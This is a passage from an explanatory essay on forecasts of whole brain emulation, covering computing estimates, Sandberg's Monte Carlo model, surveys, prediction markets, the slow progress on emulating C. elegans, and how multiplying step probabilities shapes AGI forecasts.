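| Small molecules involved in metabolism | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

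For the ordinary computer dates, Sandberg and Bostrom assume a budget of $1 million and a tenfold rise in performance per dollar roughly every six years. For supercomputers, they assume a tenfold rise every 3.7 years. They label the supercomputer dates as $1 million dates too, but those dates seem to start from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, which cost about $100 million. It is safer to read them as the years when the world's largest computer would be fast enough. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million would bring the dates forward by 19 years for ordinary computers and 11 for supercomputers.

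Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if modelling the electrical activity in each part of a neuron is enough. With ordinary computers, only a well-funded project would meet that date. The estimated date is 2049 for a project with $1 billion and 2068 for one with $1 million.

The row for spiking neurons has proved fairly accurate. An H100 does about 67 trillion of the relevant calculations a second, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. About 15,000 of these chips would provide 10^18 a second. Data centres of that size exist, but they cost far more than $1 million.

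All these dates are for computing alone. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and funding for large scanning facilities, so they had some reason to treat the computing date as a guide to when uploading would arrive. If another prerequisite arrives last, the table gives only the earliest possible date for uploading.

### Four requisites and two uncertainties

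Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, considered the whole list. They asked how plausible it was that people would develop emulation by 2063, and named four technologies it required:

- a scanner that can capture the whole brain
- a way to turn the scan into a model
- a computer powerful enough for the model
- a virtual body with surroundings to act in

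The two factors they found most uncertain were the development of tiny probes that could collect data throughout a living brain and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. Eth still considered such probes all but essential in 2017.

They combined the two uncertainties into four scenarios. In the one they judged most likely, emulation exists by 2063 and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. That scenario could still have a probability well below one half, because it only had to be more likely than each of the other three.

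Eth has since become much more pessimistic about emulation arriving before other forms of AGI. In a comment on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a very small prediction market that stood at 38%, he put the chance that emulation comes first, and by 2053, at about 1%. He put the chance of no AGI by then at roughly 40%. Dividing 1% by 40% gives 2.5%, far below the market's figure.

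His list of technologies had not changed, but he now expected one item on it to be much harder. He reasoned that because neurons evolved and were not designed, they probably affect one another through many side channels, and builders would have to find and check every channel. Anyone who understood neurons that well might also be able to build some other brain-inspired AI first. A short list can greatly understate the work involved in an item such as turning a scan into a model.

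### How Sandberg's model works

In 2014 Sandberg replaced single dates with ranges. His Monte Carlo model draws random values for the uncertain quantities, works out when emulation would arrive, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each run has seven steps:

1. Draw the level of detail an emulation needs. The draws centre on detailed electrical models of neurons and usually fall within about one level of that. The level determines how many operations a second the computer must perform.
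2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.
3. Draw a future for computer prices, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past data. Hardware is ready in the first year that the budget buys one emulation running in real time.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins.
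5. Add a delay for scanning, from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. If the draw is negative, drop the minus sign.
6. Add a separate delay for neuroscience to the same starting year, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. Take the latest of the three dates, following the maximum rule.

Suppose one run draws a requirement of 10^22 operations a second, and a budget and price curve that make the hardware affordable in 2055. Research begins in 2028. Scanning takes 9 years and is ready in 2037, while neuroscience takes 31 years and is ready in 2059. Emulation needs all three, so it arrives in 2059.

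Sandberg gave scanning a short delay because he considered it mainly engineering, comparable to sequencing the human genome. If every starting year is equally likely, the average date for scanning is about 2041. Neuroscience was the hardest part to estimate because forecasters normally look at how long similar projects took, and Sandberg thought nobody would know which projects were similar until much of the work was done.

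Of the successful runs, 2.4% reached emulation before 2040, a quarter by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Roughly a tenth succeeded only after the end of the century.

These percentages leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became good enough. With those runs included, 40% of all runs reached emulation by 2064, and the share reached half sometime between 2064 and 2080. The model also assumes that emulation is possible in principle and that neuroscientists will eventually learn to turn a scan into a model. Sandberg did not estimate the chance that either assumption is false.

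### How much depends on the computing curve

Sandberg ran the model with three forecasts of computer prices. The main one uses data collected by Koh and Magee, and the second uses an older dataset from the economist William Nordhaus. The third assumes steady exponential growth instead of an S-shaped curve.

| Computing forecast | Runs without enough hardware, ever | Median date if successful | Middle half of dates | Arrives last |
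|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Hardware 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
| Steady exponential growth | None | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually hardware |

Fewer than half of all runs ever achieve emulation with Nordhaus's data, whereas 60% do so by 2080 with Koh and Magee's. Nordhaus's data still give a median date five years earlier, because the runs with slow computing growth, which would have produced late dates, drop out of the median.

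The economist Robin Hanson objected to the curve that levels off. His main complaint, about an early version that used Nordhaus's data, was that the cost of computing soon reaches a permanent floor. In the runs that fail, it would always be cheaper to produce minds in biological brains than in manufactured devices. He found that very implausible, since biological brains seem far from the best possible design. He also pointed out that a budget that never grows implies an end to economic growth.

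The objection is a good one, but removing the floor did not make emulation arrive sooner. With exponential growth, every run eventually has enough computing power, yet the median moves later, to 2115, because the fitted exponential follows the slower long-term trend and misses the acceleration after 2000. A steeper exponential would give earlier dates. Sandberg warned that a modeller could get almost any rate of progress by choosing where in the data to start a new curve.

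The main version's 90% interval for computing in 2100 is also extremely wide, from about 10^9 to 10^46 million instructions per second per dollar. At the top of that range, a one-dollar computer would outperform the theoretical limit that Sandberg cites for a kilogram of matter. Such extreme runs don't affect the median much, because hardware stops being the bottleneck long before then, but they show how little the historical data constrain the curve.

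Sandberg told readers to take the results "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. Changing the computing curve alone moved the median by half a century, so the 2064 estimate deserves little weight. The model is more useful for showing which guesses most affect the forecast.

The model also simplifies how the prerequisites are related. The required level of detail affects its date for hardware but not its dates for scanning or neuroscience. If emulation needed the state of every protein, the model would delay only the hardware, even though microscopes would also have to capture those proteins and neuroscientists would have to learn what they do. Including this link would probably widen the range of dates. Sandberg suggested also linking scanning and neuroscience, since progress in either should speed up the other.

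The model also leaves out the costs of scanning and electricity, although in some runs a single emulation would use more power than the world now generates.

### What follows from which prerequisite comes last

Sandberg's model also estimates how sudden the arrival of emulation would be and how many emulations could run at once.

If hardware is the last prerequisite to arrive, working emulations of small animals should give people plenty of warning before human emulation. The 2008 roadmap suggests that, at any given level of detail, a computer for emulating a mouse becomes affordable about 11 years before one for emulating a human on the supercomputer trend, or about 19 years on the trend for ordinary computers. For a macaque, the gap is only three to five years.

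If neuroscience is the last prerequisite to arrive, success could be sudden. Sandberg imagined a breakthrough after a long period without visible progress, when most people would have stopped paying attention. Neuroscience comes last in about a third of the successful runs in the main version of his model, and in about half with Nordhaus's data.

If a breakthrough in neuroscience came late, computers would also have improved in the meantime. Sandberg called the result overshoot and measured it by the number of emulations $1 million could buy when the first became possible. He chose $1 million because an emulation at that price would be roughly competitive with a human worker.

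On the roadmap's trend for ordinary computers, $1 million buys 1,000 times as much computing after 19 years. Suppose $1 million could buy enough computing for one emulation in 2045, but neuroscientists did not finish the brain model until 2064. By then $1 million would be enough to run 1,000 emulations, or fewer at much higher speeds to the extent that a brain model can be split across many processors. Either would change the economy far more abruptly than a single slow and expensive emulation.

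When hardware comes last, there is by definition no overshoot. The first emulation uses its project's entire budget, so $1 million buys at most one emulation and possibly only a thousandth of one. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, a quarter of the runs overshoot by a factor of several billion or more. These are mostly runs in which the brain is unexpectedly simple, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

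Scanning comes last in only 8% of the runs. In those runs, computers and models would be ready before many people had been scanned, so a few brains might become the templates for a large number of emulations.

In the model, emulation tends to arrive earlier in runs limited by scanning or neuroscience than in runs limited by hardware. The earliest emulations would therefore often arrive with the least warning and in the most copies. This result depends partly on Sandberg's assumption that research begins within 30 years, but it is a reason not to assume that an early emulation would be a crude, isolated demonstration.

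### The model's inputs in 2026

Computing now looks like less of an obstacle than Sandberg assumed. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies more and better experimental data as the main need, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

Part of the difference comes from assuming a simpler brain model. Sandberg's draws centred on a level that needs about 10^22 operations a second. Schons's estimate for fairly simple neurons is about 10^18, 10,000 times less. On the roadmap's trend, ordinary computers would take 26 years to close that gap. If the simpler model proves inadequate, hardware could become the bottleneck again.

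Sandberg left memory out because he expected there to be enough of it many years before there was enough processing power. The roadmap had similarly estimated that $1 million would buy enough memory for a model with spiking neurons by 2019, and that ordinary computers could run the model 23 years later. Zanichelli and colleagues now report the opposite for mammal-sized brains.

His guess about scanning looks too optimistic. In his model, a complete human brain scan typically comes about a decade after serious work starts, but the US programme that began in 2023 aims to have only the infrastructure for a mouse map after ten years. With today's microscopes, a human scan would take tens of thousands of machine-years or more. Scanning should probably be the last prerequisite to arrive in more than 8% of his runs. The absence of human brain scanning so far is hardly evidence against the model,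 because only about 11% of runs would have it ready by the end of 2026 if every starting year is equally likely.

The model's most important omission now is a separate date for recording living brains. Recording would have to come under neuroscience, where Sandberg allowed the widest range. The summary of the 2025 report estimates that data collection has improved about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, researchers could record every neuron in a mouse in the mid-2060s and in a human around 2110. At the faster pace since 2008, the dates would be about 2050 for a mouse and 2075 for a human, so the choice of trend changes the human date by 35 years.

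With data as the bottleneck, emulation is closer to Sandberg's neuroscience-limited case, in which overshoot is possible. So far the overshoot would be modest. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses a forecast based on chip production, which puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, 1% of that stock could run 20 emulations in 2026 and 50 in 2027. If that growth continued for many years while neuroscientists were still collecting data, very many copies of the first successful model could run at once.

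### Schons's dates and budgets

The most detailed recent forecast comes from Schons, who expects progress up the ladder of animals:

| Brain | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval fish | Three to eight years from early 2026 | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and they apply only if the work on flies or fish succeeds. He adds that costs could easily be ten times as high, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. His range for human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. He has already allowed for AI in these dates, and expects it to speed up some stages far more than others.

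A human emulation in the late 2040s would require faster progress than several of the underlying trends. If the cost of tracing neurons keeps falling at its long-run rate, a human connectome will not come down to $10 billion until about 2078. Schons estimates that the first one would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices. That is more than his optimistic budget for the whole human project, so the budget is feasible only if microscopes and storage become much cheaper. Recording every human neuron also looks impossible by the late 2040s, so his date depends on researchers learning to predict neurons' activity from their structure and molecules, which he calls speculative.

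His date for the mouse is also tight. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, which collects the views of six researchers at the MIT brain research centre, gives an estimate of 10 to 15 years for the mouse wiring map alone. Counted from 2026, that puts the map between 2036 and 2041 and leaves at most a few years of the 2030s to fit a model to it. Schons's five-year estimate for mapping a mouse assumes a funded, dedicated project using the newest methods.

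Other recent statements give similar dates but add little independent evidence, so it is better to count them and the 2025 report as one forecast than as three. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that human emulation was probably a few decades away and that fly and zebrafish emulations could take three to eight years. One of the institute's researchers co-wrote the 2025 report, and the article quotes Schons. The LessWrong post broadly agrees with Schons's dates but relies mainly on that report. It adds that the dates seem to be for a model with frozen synapses.

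### What neuroscientists expect

Neuroscientists outside this small field expect a much longer wait. Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked their 312 participants about dates as well as memory, and 230 completed the whole survey. Of the 312, 279 had submitted work to a computational neuroscience conference and 33 specialized in how brains store memories.

The researchers defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that its behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. For each species, participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that at least one emulation would have existed. The median answers were:

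| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are less precise than they look. Participants had to choose the nearest year from a list that went from 2095 straight to 2125, so someone whose best guess was 2115 would have chosen 2125. They could also choose "Never".

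The answers are not fully consistent either. The median participant gave only a 62% chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories, even with recordings from that animal. Yet the median participant was 90% confident that a human emulation would exist by 2200. When giving dates, many may have assumed that emulation is possible, or thought of a human emulation that did not preserve anyone's memories. Some commented that "emulation" was ambiguous. The dates may therefore be too early for uploading a particular person.

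These participants know a lot about brains, but most don't specialize in emulation, and they answered before the 2025 advances in neuron tracing. Both factors could have made them too pessimistic. Schons and his colleagues know the latest methods better, but people who choose to work on emulation are likely to be more hopeful about it than most neuroscientists. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT who works on emulating small brains, said in a talk quoted by the McGovern Institute that people in Silicon Valley "lean forward" when he mentions the idea, while those in Boston tend to look suspicious.

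### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit probabilities, has had the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* open since 2019. In late 2025, the combined estimate of 173 forecasters was November 2073, with a displayed range of January 2042 to 2207.

On a companion question, forecasters gave a median estimate of $7,620 for the cost of an hour of the first emulation's experience. Running an emulation with simple neurons on today's chips would cost an estimated $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so the median implies that the price will fall only about three- to tenfold in nearly 50 years. On the roadmap's trend, it would fall by a factor of tens of millions. The forecasters may have expected a far more detailed model or much slower progress in computing. But only 41 people answered the cost question, so it may be wrong to combine their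 estimate with the forecast date.

Metaculus forecasters were much more confident that AI would come first. In *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters together gave a 1% chance that emulation would be the first way to reach human-level digital intelligence. In *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024), 76 forecasters also gave a 1% chance. Someone can therefore believe that AGI is close and still expect a long wait for uploading.

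### Why the dates differ

The forecasts differ by more than 70 years, partly because they date different events.

| Forecast | Human emulation | What counts as success | Prerequisites behind the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Before mid-century | A fast enough computer at an affordable price | Computing |
| Eth and colleagues | By 2063, in the likeliest scenario | A mind with its memories and skills intact | Scanning, translation, computing, and a body and environment |
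| Sandberg, 2014 | 2064 (median) | The first year in which one emulation could run in real time | Hardware, scanning and neuroscience |
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later | A working model of a generic human brain | Wiring, recordings, successful animal emulations and funding |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2125 (median) | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original's | Left to each participant |
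| Metaculus | 2073 | A full emulation of a human brain | Left to each forecaster |

Each run of Sandberg's model gives the earliest possible date for an emulation. He assumes that someone starts the project as soon as the last prerequisite arrives, and that fitting and testing the emulation take no extra time. The survey's participants had to estimate when an emulation would exist, which includes any years lost to weak funding, failed attempts or public opposition. So their median should be later than Sandberg's even if they agreed with him about the technology.

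Funding probably also explains part of the gap between Schons's forecast and those of the neuroscientists. He estimates what a well-funded effort could do, but Zanichelli and colleagues believe that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Someone who doubts that governments or investors will spend tens of billions of dollars could accept all of his technical estimates and still forecast a much later date.

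The predicted gap between mouse and human brain emulation depends heavily on which prerequisites are included. If computing is the only obstacle, the roadmap's trends imply a gap of 11 to 19 years. Schons's optimistic dates are also roughly 10 to 20 years apart. The survey's medians are 60 years apart, which makes sense only if participants expect the human brain to pose problems that faster computers won't solve, such as collecting enough data from living people.

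But the two sides already disagree about much smaller brains. Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish between 2029 and 2034, while the median neuroscientist gave only a 10% chance of emulating even the 300-neuron worm by 2035. Results from small animals over the next eight years could therefore show which view is closer to the truth, if both sides first agree on what a successful emulation has to do.

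## Prerequisites missing from the list

A forecast built from a list of prerequisites can be wrong even if every date on the list is right, because the list may leave something out. Alstott (2014) argued in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that whole-brain emulation depends on a complex network of technologies, and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of it. The technologies they leave out may include one that develops slowly enough to delay everything else.

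Such a bottleneck can be hard to spot. Barcoding neurons, for example, requires viruses that can deliver genes throughout a living brain. A forecaster who lists "scanning" as a single item probably wouldn't think to estimate when those viruses will be available.

Leaving a prerequisite off the list can make a forecast too early but never too late, because emulation is possible only once every prerequisite exists. In the earlier example, the route needs a scanner nobody can build before 2040 and a computer nobody can build before 2035. If it also needs a recording method that arrives in 2030, the earliest date for emulation is still 2040. If that method doesn't arrive until 2060, the earliest date is 2060.

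Omitting a prerequisite also makes the estimated probability too high. If the listed technologies have a 50% chance of all being ready by 2060, and the forgotten one independently has a 70% chance, the chance of having everything by then is 35%. Mistakes about individual dates can partly cancel out, since some are too early and others too late, but omissions can only make the overall forecast too early.

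### Finding a bottleneck with poor forecasts

Alstott also found that forecasters may be able to predict bottlenecks even when their individual forecasts are noisy. A calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose one technology will arrive in 2045 and another in 2070, and forecasts of each have random errors with a standard deviation of ten years. A forecaster would put the two in the right order 96% of the time. With nine technologies due in 2045 and one in 2070, the forecaster would pick out the later one 81% of the time.

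If the two dates were only five years apart, the forecaster would get the order right 64% of the time. But a mistake would matter less, because the wrong choice would be nearly as slow as the right one.

A forecast based on prerequisites can account only for technologies that somebody has thought to include. Alstott therefore wanted the whole network of technologies described in detail, so that forecasters could search it for bottlenecks. He also advised researchers to work on those bottlenecks, since faster progress there would immediately bring emulation closer.

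The advice is sound, but it depends on identifying the right bottleneck. In the main version of Sandberg's model, also from 2014, the most common bottleneck was computer hardware. Someone who used that result to follow the advice would have worked on chips, which the computer industry was improving anyway, while recordings of living brains remained scarce.

### What the worm's wiring left out

The worm *C. elegans* provides the clearest example of why a list of prerequisites can be incomplete. Biologists took about 15 years to make the 1986 map of its wiring, which they pieced together from five worms. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Computers have long been powerful enough to simulate a few hundred simple neurons, so a list containing only scanning, tracing and computing power would have made uploading the worm look almost finished.

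In *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), Jeff Kaufman predicted a worm simulation in about ten years. David Dalrymple, who was then working on the problem at MIT, told Kaufman that he expected to finish in two or three years and would be extremely surprised if the problem was still open in 2020. The problem is still open after at least six attempts.

| Project | Begun | Result |
|---|---|---|
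| NemaSys, University of Oregon | Late 1990s | Planned to include every neuron and the body, but published no simulation |
| Perfect *C. elegans* Project | 1998 | Published an initial report on an unfinished simulation |
| Virtual *C. elegans*, Hiroshima University | About 2004 | A model worm that backs away from a poke on the head |
| OpenWorm | 2011 | A model worm with basic crawling, but no feedback from body to brain |
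| Nemaload, led by Dalrymple | 2011 | Ended by 2013 without a working model |
| BAAIWorm | 2024 | A model with 136 neurons that zigzags along a chemical trail |

The first missing prerequisite was knowledge of how the synapses work. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain scanning, told Kaufman that researchers did not know whether many of the worm's synapses excite or inhibit the next cell. Dalrymple compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with everything erased except the wires. The Hiroshima team had to use machine learning to find connection strengths that produced the right reaction to a poke, so its model shows only that some set of strengths can produce that reaction.

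Researchers traditionally measured such properties directly by attaching tiny electrodes to individual neurons. They could measure only about three neurons at a time, according to Asterisk's *we can must and will simulate nematode brains* (2025). They also had to dissect the worm and hold it still. Asterisk argues that the earlier projects failed largely because better tools did not yet exist. Microscopes fast enough and calcium indicators bright enough to record many neurons at once became available only between about 2013 and 2015.

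Even with those tools, the recordings are incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one of the largest sets, from 2023. It covers about 150 neurons in the heads of roughly 60 moving worms, in 16-minute sessions with fewer than two measurements a second. A newer labelling method makes neurons much easier to identify in a moving worm by giving them distinctive colours, but researchers still need a separate indicator to see their activity.

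A list written in 1986 would probably also have left out how much of the worm's signalling bypasses its wiring. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, partly because neurons release chemicals that act beyond the synapse. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors.

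*Every route counts, but some count more* (Valverde-Albacete, 2026) models the worm's signalling as five layers whose combination changes over time: electrical connections, chemical synapses, monoamines (a group that includes dopamine and serotonin), neuropeptides and hormones. A wiring diagram shows only the first two. In each of the five networks it studies, the paper finds a few dominant feedback loops, including some that biologists already knew. The analysis could help researchers choose which circuits to test next, but it is not an emulation of a worm.

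### What the best worm models can do

BAAIWorm is the most complete model Zanichelli and colleagues describe. It divides each of its 136 neurons into compartments less than 2 micrometres long and includes 14 types of ion channel. The neurons control 96 muscles in a simulated body, and the body's movements change what the neurons sense. This closed loop is an advance on OpenWorm, which supplied many of BAAIWorm's parts.

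The team checked its models of five neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the others' properties by grouping similar neurons. It then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity pattern resembled calcium recordings. Because the team tuned the synapses to fit these recordings, the fit does not show that the synapses match a real worm's. The model also includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and produces only one kind of movement.

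In 2024, Simeon and colleagues instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the worms' neurons would do next. The networks don't model the biology, so even with much better predictions they would be a simulation rather than an emulation. Their predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated, from how errors fell as the data grew, that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

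None of these models passes the test that Kaufman proposed in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014). The test resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's idea of training an animal before the scan, but uses two groups of worms trained to respond in opposite ways to the same stimulus. Each worm's model should respond as its group had learned to. Kaufman also wanted the models to be able to learn new responses. He wrote this after news reports that scientists had uploaded a worm, when they had built a robot whose controller used the worm's wiring. The robot's builder seems to have set every connection to the same strength, either positive or negative.

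### Kaufman's revision and the shortage of people

Kaufman used the worm to estimate when people could upload a human. He reasoned that if uploading a worm took 25 years in all, and a human needed 100 times as much discovery, uploading a human would take 2,500 years at the same pace. He guessed that early success might attract ten times the effort, which would reduce this to 250 years. He allowed for "huge uncertainties" and concluded only that nobody would upload a person this century.

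The 250-year estimate should carry little weight because both multipliers are guesses. If uploading a human needed only ten times as much discovery as uploading a worm, the same calculation would give 25 years. Kaufman also left out progress in computing and scanning, which he thought were advancing quickly on their own. The useful part of his forecast was the ten-year estimate for the worm, because people could check it.

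By 2021 it had clearly failed. In the comments on the LessWrong post *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), Kaufman said that worm uploading was "nowhere near on track". Another commenter asked what he would think if researchers uploaded a worm in 2042. He replied that he would still expect human uploading to be at least 58 years away, and that such a long wait for the worm would make him more pessimistic.

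His critic replied that a lack of money and staff had slowed work on the worm, so the slow progress was little evidence of how hard the problem was. Dalrymple's account supports this. He admitted that he had been overconfident about the technology of 2012, but even more so about other people continuing the work. He recalled that between 2014 and 2017 an undergraduate intern spent a month on it once or twice, which he estimated was 3% to 8% of the worldwide effort. If so, the worldwide total for those four years was between one and six person-years.

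Dalrymple estimated that Nemaload needed about $1 million. It raised roughly a tenth of that, mostly from the investor Peter Thiel, who then lost interest. Dalrymple thought academics avoided the work because it required advances in several specialities at once and might not produce the kind of scientific explanation that advances a career.

This is a good reason not to treat the 40 years since 1986 as 40 years of serious effort. But it doesn't justify Kaufman's or Dalrymple's date. Somebody has to want to pay for an emulation, and a list of technologies leaves that out. A forecaster who estimated only the time needed for the technical work should have said that the date assumed full funding.

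The worm may also be a misleading guide because it is unusually hard to record. Most of its neurons seem to signal through small, gradual changes in voltage rather than spikes. These changes are difficult to detect optically and don't suit the standard spiking model used for flies. Microscopes can cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain but only about half of the worm's neurons, even though the fish has over 300 times as many. Researchers can also hold the fish still in a gel without anaesthetic.

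Hayworth suggested in 2011 that a well-mapped piece of mammalian brain, such as the retina, might be far easier to emulate than the worm. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm disagreed, pointing out that the worm had a complete connectome and a name for every cell, whereas the retina had neither, and that experiments on worms were much cheaper. The fish recordings support Hayworth's view that a larger nervous system can be easier to study, but they don't show that a mammal's brain would be, because light can't reach most of it.

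The long delay in emulating the worm is therefore weak evidence about how many years a human emulation will take, but much stronger evidence that emulation requires more than a wiring diagram and enough computing power.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two much better funded projects had the opposite problem. Blue Brain began in 2005 at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, Switzerland, with an IBM supercomputer. In a 2009 TED talk, its founder, Henry Markram, said his team could build a human brain within ten years. By 2015 the team had published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, while a human brain has more than two million times as many.

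Markram also led the campaign for the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. According to Asterisk, he secured about €1 billion from the European Union, though many people even then considered the plan to simulate a human brain unrealistic. The project ended without simulating one. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, one surveyed expert cites the project as a reason to expect no whole-brain emulation soon.

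At the end, the project mainly lacked data. It could buy computing time, but no laboratory could supply a human connectome, let alone the strengths of its synapses or recordings of all its neurons. Blue Brain had used algorithms to infer the wiring in its rat model from tissue samples. This method can produce a circuit typical of rats, but it cannot recover the connections of a particular animal.

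Nobody in 1986 could have known how much of the worm's signalling bypassed its synapses, but neuroscientists in 2009 knew they had no map of a human brain, and the roadmap published a year earlier had listed scanning as a requirement. Markram's forecast failed mainly because he expected to work around a known prerequisite, so a more complete list would not have helped much.

The Human Brain Project's goals were vague, so it is also hard to say how badly it failed. Asterisk blames the project for a lasting stigma on brain simulation. That stigma may have made it harder to fund the smaller projects that were trying to collect the missing data.

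### What today's lists may leave out

Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. They concentrate on electrical activity, wiring, molecular labels that distinguish types of cell and synapse, and computing. They cover neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave, only briefly, and do not discuss in detail which genes brain cells use or which proteins they make. Several of the topics they cover lightly could become bottlenecks.

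Glial cells are one candidate. These non-neuronal cells support neurons and may also affect how they signal. Zanichelli and colleagues say only that a minimal emulation would "possibly" include non-neuronal cells, because nobody knows how much they matter. If they are essential, researchers will have to measure and model what they do, and recording neurons alone will not be enough.

Neuropeptides are a stronger candidate for a missing prerequisite, because they are known to affect behaviour and, as of late 2025, no worm model included them. A forecast that assumes researchers will soon record every neuron's electrical activity could still be wrong by decades if uploading also requires recording each neuron's chemistry.

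The third candidate is a way to label hundreds of different proteins throughout a brain. These proteins sit in the neuron's outer membrane and control its electrical behaviour. Current methods can label about 20. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, which assesses a later plan by Dalrymple (davidad is his username), describes this labelling as the most likely reason for the plan to fail.

### Listing things that prove unnecessary

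A forecaster who responds to Alstott by listing everything that might matter can make the opposite error, because an unnecessary item either leaves the forecast unchanged or makes it too late. In the earlier example, if emulation did not need the recording method due in 2060, the correct date would again be 2040. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

*Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* sets out an argument for leaving out most of what is in a brain, including chemical changes to DNA and the microtubules that support a cell's structure:

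1. People can react to things quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster.
2. In that time, chemicals can't spread much further than the tiny gap at a synapse.
3. Any other signal involved must therefore be electrical.
4. Electrical signals depend on a difference in voltage, which in brain tissue exists only across membranes.

If this is right, an emulation needs to reproduce the synapses and the electrical properties of the membranes but can leave out much of the cell's interior. That would remove several very difficult items from the list.

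The argument is fairly convincing for quick reactions, such as recognising a face. It is weaker for hunger, mood and learning, which develop slowly enough for chemicals to spread and cells to make new proteins. In worms, some neuropeptides take effect within seconds and others over hours, so an emulation without them might pass only short tests.

Researchers can test whether a feature is necessary by removing it from a detailed model. When the BAAIWorm team removed synapses, gap junctions or the neurons' fine branches, the network's activity changed and the simulated worm moved forward less well. But the team had tuned the model with those features present, so removing them might have disrupted the model even if a real worm could manage without them. A fairer test would be to tune a second model without the feature, then see which model better predicts new recordings.

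Such tests need an animal in which researchers can measure nearly everything. Zanichelli and colleagues think the worm may be the only common laboratory animal that can be modeled in extreme detail. But the worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses, so a feature that proves essential in a worm might be unnecessary in a person.

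## Multiplying the probabilities of the steps

Some forecasters use a list of prerequisites to estimate a probability instead of a date. They pick a deadline, treat each thing that must happen by then as a step, give every step a probability and multiply. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance that they all succeed, whether or not the steps influence each other, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone pays for a human brain scan in time to finish it by 2060, and a 60% chance that the scan succeeds if they do. The chance of a finished scan is then 30%.

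The answer is very sensitive to small differences between high probabilities.

| Chance of each step | Five steps | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Hardly anyone can tell an 80% chance from a 90% chance when the event is decades away and will happen at most once. Yet changing the probability of each of ten steps from 80% to 90% more than triples their product.

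### A ten-step forecast of AI

The fullest example in AI forecasting is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered in a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance if the earlier steps succeed | Product so far |
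|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 per hour of human work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
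| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

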